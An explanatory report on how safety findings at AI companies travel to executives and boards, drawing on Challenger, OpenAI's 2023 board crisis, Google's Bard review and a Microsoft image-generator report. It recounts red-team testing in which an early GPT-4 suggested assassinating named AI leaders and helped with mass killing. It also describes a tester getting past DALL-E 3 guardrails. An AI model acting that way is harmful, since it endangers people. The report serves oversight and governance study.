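# How alarming findings inside AI companies reach, or fail to reach, leadership and boards

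## How a finding travels from a researcher to a board, and where it can stop

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and monitor how customers use them. These employees are often the first to notice a problem, such as a worrying test result, an incident, a security weakness or a breach of the company's own policy. In this report, a "finding" is any such problem that bears on safety. Most people who make a finding have no power to delay a release or notify a regulator on the company's behalf, so they have to pass it to someone with more authority. This is called escalation, and it can involve several managers and review groups before the finding reaches the chief executive or the board of directors.

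The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger is one of the best-documented cases of a warning stopping partway up a chain of command. On January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in freezing weather. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal in the cold, and that evening the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the advice, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it. Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall manager whose job included passing such matters up, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had made the decision not to do so. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the two officials above him in the launch decision, did not hear of the objection before the launch. Challenger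 broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts.

### The seven stages

A finding inside an AI company has a similar distance to cover.

1. Someone notices it.
2. Someone judges it significant, and not just noise, a known quirk or a flaw in the test.
3. Someone reports it to a manager, a review team or an incident channel.
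4. Triage passes it on. Triage is the first decision, by on-call staff or reviewers, on how serious a report is and who needs to know.
5. It reaches leadership, meaning the chief executive and the senior executives who run the company.
6. It reaches the board, meaning the directors who oversee leadership and can replace the chief executive.
7. Someone decides about outside disclosure: whether to tell regulators, affected third parties or the public.

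A legal deadline can force a company to decide about outside disclosure before the board has heard anything, but that decision still depends on the early stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company handles incidents. A potential incident can come to light through automated monitoring, an employee's escalation, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams look for its root cause, scope and impact, and the company analyzes whether the law requires a report to the authorities or whether some other outreach is advisable. If staff do not classify an event as an incident at the start, there is no obvious way for it to reach that disclosure analysis.

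### Staff, leadership and directors

Job titles vary, but the division of labor is much the same everywhere. Evaluation teams test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and for signs that it deceives people or evades control. Security teams protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and investigate intrusions. On-call staff take turns answering alerts and often make the first triage decision. Safety reviewers weigh the evidence and advise on whether a release can go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives this advice and leadership makes the decision. OpenAI announced the group in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on the tests and safeguards its most capable models need. The group was to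 prepare leadership and the board for safety decisions and to maintain a fast track for emergencies.

Directors are further from the daily work. They set priorities, oversee risk and can remove executives, and they may give the detailed work on safety to a committee. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company. In September 2026 the foundation announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would join the committee. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and its members meet safety and security staff. The full board gets periodic briefings. Committee members are therefore closer to the evidence than other directors, who mostly see what others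 have selected for them.

Boards in general depend on executives for information, which Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes as a principal-agent problem. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but those from outside the company work part-time and get their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. Even without lying, an executive with twenty minutes on the agenda has to leave most things out, and can easily describe a result that would delay a launch as preliminary.

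### Silence

Some findings stop with the person who made them. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They focus on why most people in an organization keep quiet, more than on why one timid person does. They argue that employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it will change nothing.

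*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account for general readers, traces both beliefs back to managers. People dislike negative feedback, and managers find it less credible and more threatening from subordinates than from their own bosses. Some managers also assume that employees are out for themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Staff pick up on these attitudes, and rumors add to the effect. When someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues connect the two events, rightly or wrongly, and spread the story. Tall hierarchies make the problem worse because executives seldom meet people several levels down and so have little reason to trust them. Leaders may then mistake employees' silence for agreement.

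The numbers behind this are suggestive at best. Of the working MBA students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had been in situations where they felt unable to raise a concern. *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, the Institute for PR's summary of a 2003 study, gives the same percentage. For that study, the two researchers and a colleague interviewed 40 full-time employees. Futility was the third most common reason those employees gave for keeping quiet, according to an article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. Forty interviews about workflow and ethics in assorted firms cannot establish how common silence is in AI laboratories, but they do suggest that protection from punishment is only part of a remedy. Aviation's "just culture", under which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, addresses fear. An engineer who stays quiet because they expect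 no one to act on a report probably needs to see that earlier reports led to action.

### Normalization of deviance

People can stay silent about a problem only if they recognize it. In the Challenger records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found people who followed their procedures and, flight by flight, talked themselves into accepting a defect. She named this the normalization of deviance. She had expected something closer to deliberate silence. As she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers" who knew the danger and gambled.

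*Changing NASA* (2006), a chapter in a NASA history volume, describes how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The design specifications did not allow hot gas to erode them. When erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight, engineers inspected the damage, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became the precedent for later ones. Later signals were easy to misread. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Other incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage recurred so often that it looked normal, and NASA downgraded it in its official risk categories.

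NASA went through the same process with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and, in 2003, fatally damaged Columbia. O-ring erosion had prompted memos raising concerns, but foam prompted none before Columbia's last flight, because NASA had treated the damage as a maintenance matter since the first mission. In terms of the seven stages, people noticed the foam every time but did not judge it significant, so the finding stopped at that stage.

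Vaughan adds a second mechanism, structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work hides how serious a problem is even when nobody is concealing anything. NASA's top administrators relied on project groups for engineering analysis, and those groups passed up their conclusion that the erosion was acceptable. The four-tier review before each flight was adversarial and open to all, but the reviewers worked from the project groups' analysis and ratified it.

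AI developers are vulnerable to the same drift. Models often behave strangely, and a tester who has seen four successive versions cheat on coding tasks could easily record cheating by the fifth as a known issue. Schuett adds that the people who evaluate a model are often the people who built it, and because they want to release it, they may play down a worrying result without realizing it.

The Presidential Commission put more of the blame on particular managers. It criticized a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. If those managers were the only cause, new managers and stricter rules should be enough. NASA tightened its procedures after 1986 and brought astronauts into management, but the pattern returned 17 years later, which favors Vaughan's reading. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because the Commission had also asked for a headquarters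 safety office with direct authority over every safety unit in the agency, and NASA set up the office without that authority.

### Loss across layers of hierarchy

Even candid and alert people garble what they pass on. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) used this to explain why firms cannot grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts that Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments with chains of people. In one, 18 people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Participants in such chains often believed they had kept everything important.

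Williamson calls the cumulative effect control loss. It affects instructions going down as well as information coming up, and it occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' goals. Conflicting goals make it worse. If each handover preserves a fraction *a* of the content and there are *n* levels, *a* to the power *n* − 1 remains at the end. If one handover preserves 90% and the next preserves 95%, 85.5% remains.

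Removing layers of management means fewer handovers, but it leaves each manager less time to listen to any one person. A hundred workers need four levels if each manager handles five people, and three if each handles ten. Williamson similarly argued that a top executive who is already fully occupied can take in news from a new division only by giving up detail about the old ones. This limit is even tighter for a director who has only a few days a month for the company.

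### A worked example

The same multiplication gives a feel for how many findings arrive at all. Five steps separate noticing from the board: judging the finding significant, reporting it, passing it through triage, bringing it to leadership and bringing it to the board. Suppose each step passes on 80% of the serious findings that reach it. The share that arrives is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

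If a serious finding has to pass through five people to reach the board, and each of them forwards four out of five such findings, the board misses about two in three. For 90% to reach the board, each person would have to forward about 98%.

Now add a second channel of the same quality, perhaps a hotline to a board committee. If it works independently of the first, a finding is lost only when both channels fail, and the share that arrives rises to

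1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55.

Real channels are rarely independent. Both need somebody to judge the finding significant, and may end with the same executive deciding what the board sees. If the two channels share those two steps and differ only in the three between, the chance that the finding reaches the board drops from 55% to about 49%. If they always fail for the same reason, because everyone already believes the behavior is harmless, the chance stays at 33%, the same as with one channel.

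NASA had parallel channels before the Challenger disaster. A task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was testing the booster joints, and some of them were increasingly alarmed, but the task force did not report to Aldrich's office. NASA also required its projects to log every flight anomaly and submit it to that office. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so, as Aldrich told the Presidential Commission, it never entered the log. The safety staff might have been another channel, but the Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

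The percentages are hypothetical, and 80% a step is probably too high for findings that threaten a launch date. At 60% a step, only 8% would reach the board. Some findings can stop without loss, because many alarms are false and a board that received all of them would learn little. According to Vaughan's account of the Commission's findings, NASA's list of critical items had grown so long that each item seemed less serious.

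### Three outcomes

When a warning changes nothing, one of three things has usually happened. The warning never reached the person who could have acted. It reached them, but softened, shortened or stripped of its recommendation. Or it reached them intact and they overruled it. People arguing about whether "the company knew" tend not to distinguish between these cases.

All three outcomes happened to the same warning on the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers put their objection directly to their vice presidents, who overruled it. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, heard at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas told the Presidential Commission that his view would have changed if he had known the engineers were nearly unanimous. Aldrich and Moore heard nothing.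 The outcome can therefore differ for each recipient, and establishing it requires knowing what that person had received and when.

Each kind of failure also needs a different remedy. If nobody passed the finding up, a safer way to report it helps. If someone altered it on the way, the recipient needs the original test report or a conversation with whoever wrote it. Neither remedy helps when the decision-maker had the facts and went ahead anyway. Overruling a warning is not in itself misconduct, since some warnings are wrong and weighing them is part of an executive's job. But the board should hear of the disagreement if an executive overruled the warning, and possibly a regulator should if the board did.

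## OpenAI, 2022–2023: what the board says it was not told

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. Directors who voted for the dismissal have since said that Altman withheld information from them for years and sometimes lied to them. Altman denies it. The dispute is unusually well documented because many of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against Altman and the company.

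### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman testified that after Musk left its board in February 2018, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary, so they could replace its chief executive even if investors objected.

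The OpenAI board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that one of its board's most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account of her testimony, the structure worked only if leadership kept the board informed.

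By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, whom Fortune (2023) described as director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. The board had once had nine members. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counts the three who left as allies of Altman and thinks not replacing them was a blunder. With six members, the three outsiders needed only one insider to form a majority.

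### Toner's claims

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said, giving several examples, that Altman had made it very hard for the board to do its job, and that there was always an innocent explanation for each incident. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment for *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

Toner says the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She took it as a sign that Altman did not want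 to help the board oversee him.

Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, supports her account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication to directors. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but two directors have now given matching accounts under oath.

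The launch of ChatGPT probably looked less important beforehand than it does now. Staff reportedly thought of it as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. Altman could honestly have thought the launch too minor to report to the board.

Toner also says that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company and did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. The fund was worth $175 million, and its profits would not have gone to OpenAI's investors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Altman said that the arrangement was temporary, was made for tax reasons and did not benefit him. He does not seem to dispute that he owned the fund. The public evidence about what he told the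 directors consists of Toner's recollection and Hagey's sources.

Toner also says that on several occasions Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so directors could not judge how well those processes worked. She did not go into detail on the podcast.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

In March 2025, Hagey published some of the missing detail in an excerpt from a book based on insiders' accounts. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

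If Hagey's account is right, the board received false information about the enhancements and none about the India test, so directors could not ask whether anyone outside the two companies should know about the test. Mowshowitz, who is highly critical of Altman, argues that the test may have permanently affected later AI models because its results ended up in training data, but this is speculative. The breach of the approval process would matter even if the test had done no harm, because the directors were relying on that process.

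The evidence here is weaker than it is for ChatGPT, because it comes from what insiders told a reporter. The committee's own records of what it approved would be much better evidence.

### A tester who went to a director

At least one warning about a model's behavior did reach a director, from someone outside OpenAI's staff. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes getting early access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022. He then joined OpenAI's red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems. He thought only half of the team's 30 or so members were engaged. He says he worked 80 hours a week on it for two months.

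The version Labenz tested tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version still failed when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. Staff thanked him but would not tell him what conditions a model had to meet before release.

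So Labenz went to a member of the board. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it, though she was confident she could get access. OpenAI staff then removed Labenz from the red team, saying he had been talking to people outside the company. They told the director he should not be trusted, and she wrote to him that she would handle the matter internally from then on.

This account comes only from Labenz, who published it in the days after Altman's dismissal and does not name the director. OpenAI had a defensible reason to remove Labenz from the red team, since he had also consulted friends in AI safety research about an unreleased model. He was reassured a few weeks later, when ChatGPT launched with much better safeguards than he had seen as a red teamer. Still, a director heard a firsthand account of a model behaving dangerously, and the people whose work Labenz was criticizing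 then told her not to trust him.

### Two executives and a 52-page memo

In October 2023 two of Altman's executives were complaining about him to the outside directors. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided in her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also told directors about her doubts. Toner described the problem as "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and neither executive's main complaint was about a test result.

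That same month Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, which McCauley had not said. Sutskever later testified that publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported Toner's removal.

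The clearest account of Sutskever's part in the dismissal is his sworn deposition of October 1, 2025, much of which is available as the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

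The memo shows what Sutskever told the directors, but much of it was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He repeated her claims about why Altman had left an earlier job without checking them with the person she had heard them from. He testified that he had not thought to check because he fully believed her.

One section of the memo dealt with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint safety board, and the company's head lawyer denied having said so. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge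 for matters like this."

Murati had firsthand knowledge of at least her own conversation with Altman. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, lawyers asked her whether Altman was truthful when he told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review, and she answered no. Her testimony is good evidence of what Altman told her but weaker evidence of what the legal team had told him. It does not establish that the model was released without a review. Even Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review might have been reasonable, and objects only to the alleged lie about the legal team.

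At the trial, Schizer gave an opinion about a hypothetical case. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. It was not his role to decide whether the events took place.

### The dismissal and the return

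On November 16, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement the next day, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. They did not even tell Murati their reasons. Mowshowitz, drawing on Hagey, thinks they kept quiet largely to protect her, since much of their information had come from her.

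The directors lost the staff's support by staying silent. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." Sutskever also said he had signed to save the company.

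According to Sutskever, the executives argued that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent with it. Her position made some sense for a director whose duty was to the mission, but it was unlikely to persuade people who were about to lose their workplace. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no plan in case the staff left with him.

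Altman testified that he would come back only if the old board left. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024, the same month Altman rejoined the board.

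WilmerHale found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. In his deposition, Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the old board had acted in good faith, O'Brien and Hadero reported.

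WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security." It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This finding is OpenAI's best response to the claim that the directors fired Altman over a dangerous model. Toner largely agrees with it, and has rejected the theory that a technical advance frightened the board.

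But the conclusion is about the directors' motives. They could have acted because they no longer trusted Altman and still have received inaccurate information about safety reviews. WilmerHale also did not include Altman's statements to the board among the things it ruled out. The firm concluded that the board's announcement, which cited a lack of candor, had accurately described the board's reasons. OpenAI's summary leaves open whether the charge was true. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) treated the review as ending speculation that Altman had been "up to something nefarious," which is more than the summary supports.

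OpenAI did not publish the investigation report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary has nothing specific about the three GPT-4 enhancements, the India test, GPT-4 Turbo or the Startup Fund. WilmerHale did look into the management and governance issues raised with the old board, so it may well have reached a view on some of these, but outsiders cannot tell whether it confirmed them, rejected them or left them aside. Zilis testified that what bothered her most about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

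### Altman's account

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony and did not agree. He did not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal," and Quartz (2026) reported that he complained the directors had offered little to justify it.

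Miscommunication could explain much of what is in the memo. For example, Sutskever counted it as lying that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager who hates to disappoint people might do that without planning to deceive anyone, and Murati described Altman as telling people what they wanted to hear. Miscommunication less easily explains how one approval was reported as three.

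Altman's accusers have their own interests. Toner and McCauley are defending the decision to fire him, over which they lost their board seats. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. However, Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so he seems to have little to gain from damaging it.

On May 18, 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle who was right. The lawsuit was in any case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Altman's candor with his directors was only part of the evidence.

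### Safety findings and business information

Only some of these complaints involve safety findings. The Startup Fund was a potential conflict of interest, and the alleged attempt to remove Toner was board politics. The ChatGPT launch was mostly product news. Toner and Zilis complained about the lack of notice but did not allege that Altman had hidden a bad test result.

The safety disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are about whether OpenAI's required reviews took place and whether they were reported truthfully. They do not include an allegation that a review found a danger and Altman kept it from the board. Of these cases, only Labenz's warning concerned what a model actually did, and a director heard it.

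The business matters still had some bearing on safety, because the directors relied on the chief executive for information about both. A director who learns that he did not mention his ownership of a fund has reason to question his reports on safety reviews. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Such doubts are a reasonable ground for replacing a chief executive, but they are not evidence that he concealed any particular danger.

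### Whether the directors could have asked for more

The directors probably could have found out more for themselves. The director whom Labenz approached could have used GPT-4 but had not. Toner eventually found out how many enhancements the joint safety board had approved, so a director could get that information. Sutskever testified that he had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently in 2023, and that he did not think Toner had attended every board meeting in person.

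The directors also did little to check the memo. Sutskever had suggested people they might talk to, including two employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had talked to them, and he could not recall discussing it with the other directors. A few conversations could have given the directors firsthand accounts in place of Murati's version of events, but might also have alerted Altman, which Sutskever feared.

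Asking more questions would not have solved everything, because directors cannot ask about a test in India that they have never heard of. If they ask the chief executive about approvals and he gets the number wrong, they may be worse off, because they now think they know the answer. They needed to see the joint safety board's decisions themselves or have someone, such as an internal auditor, check them. OpenAI moved some way in this direction in September 2024, when it gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to supervise evaluations and delay launches (Fortune, 2024).

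Toner and McCauley drew a broader lesson in the Economist in 2024, arguing that companies' self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They may be right, but their own experience is limited evidence, because the board's haste and its refusal to explain itself also contributed to the outcome. A more experienced board might have avoided both.

### What the informants risked

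Murati had the most immediate reason to be careful. According to Hagey's reporting, as Mowshowitz relays it, Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's memo covered this episode under the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback." He had not spoken to the head of human resources about it, so the section presumably gives Murati's account.

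Sutskever, a co-founder and director, testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." His delay seems to reflect the sense of futility that Morrison and Milliken described, even though he had a vote on the board.

Ordinary employees had less protection than either of them. OpenAI's exit agreements included a promise not to criticize the company, and departing staff who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to stay free to speak. When the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. The agreements did not directly stop current staff from going to a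 board member, because they applied only to people who were leaving, but they could still have discouraged former employees from describing what they had seen.

After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It could help a junior tester whose report many colleagues could have written. It would have helped Murati less, because her evidence included screenshots of her own messages, which Altman could easily have traced to her.

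## Google and Microsoft, 2023–2024: warnings rewritten or redirected below the top

In a large company, most findings have to get past several people before they reach the chief executive, and those people may summarize a report or decide that it belongs to someone else. At Google in early 2023, a director reportedly rewrote her own reviewers' warning about the chatbot Bard before senior executives decided whether to launch it. At Microsoft that December, an incident team closed an engineer's report about an image generator on the day he filed it and suggested that he contact OpenAI.

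### The Bard risk assessment

In April 2023, The New York Times and Bloomberg both published investigations of Bard's launch. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints the Times article, and Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints Bloomberg's. Both newsrooms relied on internal documents and current and former employees, most unnamed.

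Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red." Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told a meeting of research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects. Jen Gennai, who attended, directed the Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed products against Google's AI principles. The Times heard a recording in which she relayed Walker's message to her staff. According to Bloomberg, she also told the group in December that some compromises might be necessary. She said products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough on "fairness," Google's term for reducing bias.

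Google asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee pleaded with Google not to launch Bard, in a post to an internal message group that nearly 7,000 people saw.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They thought the chatbot was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google released Bard to some users on March 21 and called it an experiment.

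Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration." She told Bloomberg the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

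These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Gennai agrees that she changed the analysis and that a version of it went to more senior people. She does not deny removing the recommendation, and her remark about what reviewers were supposed to do reads as a reason for removing it. She could also have added risks to the list while describing the existing ones as less severe. The accounts still disagree over whether her version made Bard look safer than the reviewers thought it was. Neither newsroom published the two documents.

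It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had advised against launching. They could easily have known that some employees were unhappy, given the message board post's 7,000 views, but a formal recommendation from the product's assigned reviewers should carry more weight. Gennai's rule has some logic, since reviewers assess risks and executives decide which to accept, but executives can still make that decision after reading a recommendation.

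None of this shows that the launch was a mistake. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The senior leaders might have approved the same limited launch even if they had read the original.

### Why an edited summary differs from a suppressed one

If the Times's sources are right, the warning in the Bard assessment arrived in softened form, which can be harder to detect than a warning that never arrived.

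Suppose two reviewers list five risks in a new chatbot, call two of them severe and advise against launching. If their director withholds the review, executives who expect one before every launch would notice it was missing and might ask for it. If the director instead sends up a list of eight risks, all described as moderate, with no recommendation, the executives have no reason to ask for another review, because this one is longer than the original and looks more thorough.

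The reviewers also get a false impression. They know that the executives received their assessment and the launch went ahead, so they will probably conclude that the executives read their advice and rejected it. The executives may think the reviewers had no serious objection. Each side could correct the other in a five-minute conversation, but neither sees any need for one. William Lucas was in much the same position as the executives on the morning of the Challenger launch, when he heard that Thiokol's engineers no longer objected.

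The edited version then becomes the official record. If the chatbot later harms someone, a board member or regulator who investigates will find that executives considered a review. They would need both versions to discover what the executives had not seen.

Companies cannot ban editing, because executives do not have time to read every assessment in full and reviewers make mistakes that their director should correct. But a reader who has only the final version cannot tell whether an edit corrected the assessment or softened it. A company could fix much of this with little effort by attaching the original, marking the changes and letting reviewers add a sentence if they disagree. If Gennai did strengthen the assessment, a marked-up copy would have shown it, so this practice would protect honest editors too.

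Gennai had heard directly from Google's top lawyer that releasing AI products was the company's priority, and she then decided how to describe the risks of releasing one. She may have edited in good faith, but the arrangement gave her a reason to see the reviewers' concerns as manageable.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, warned colleagues in an email that worrying about things the company could fix later would be a fatal error, the Times reported. That month Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, although its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

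Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI products in his free time, according to CNBC reporting that OODA Loop excerpted. One of them was Copilot Designer, an image generator that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. GeekWire published a detailed chronology of what he did next, based largely on his letters and statements.

On December 1, 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around DALL-E 3's safety guardrails. They instructed him to file a report in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal security incident system. The incident team replied the same day that it monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that his report did not seem to affect either. It said he should try OpenAI's website and that it was closing the case.

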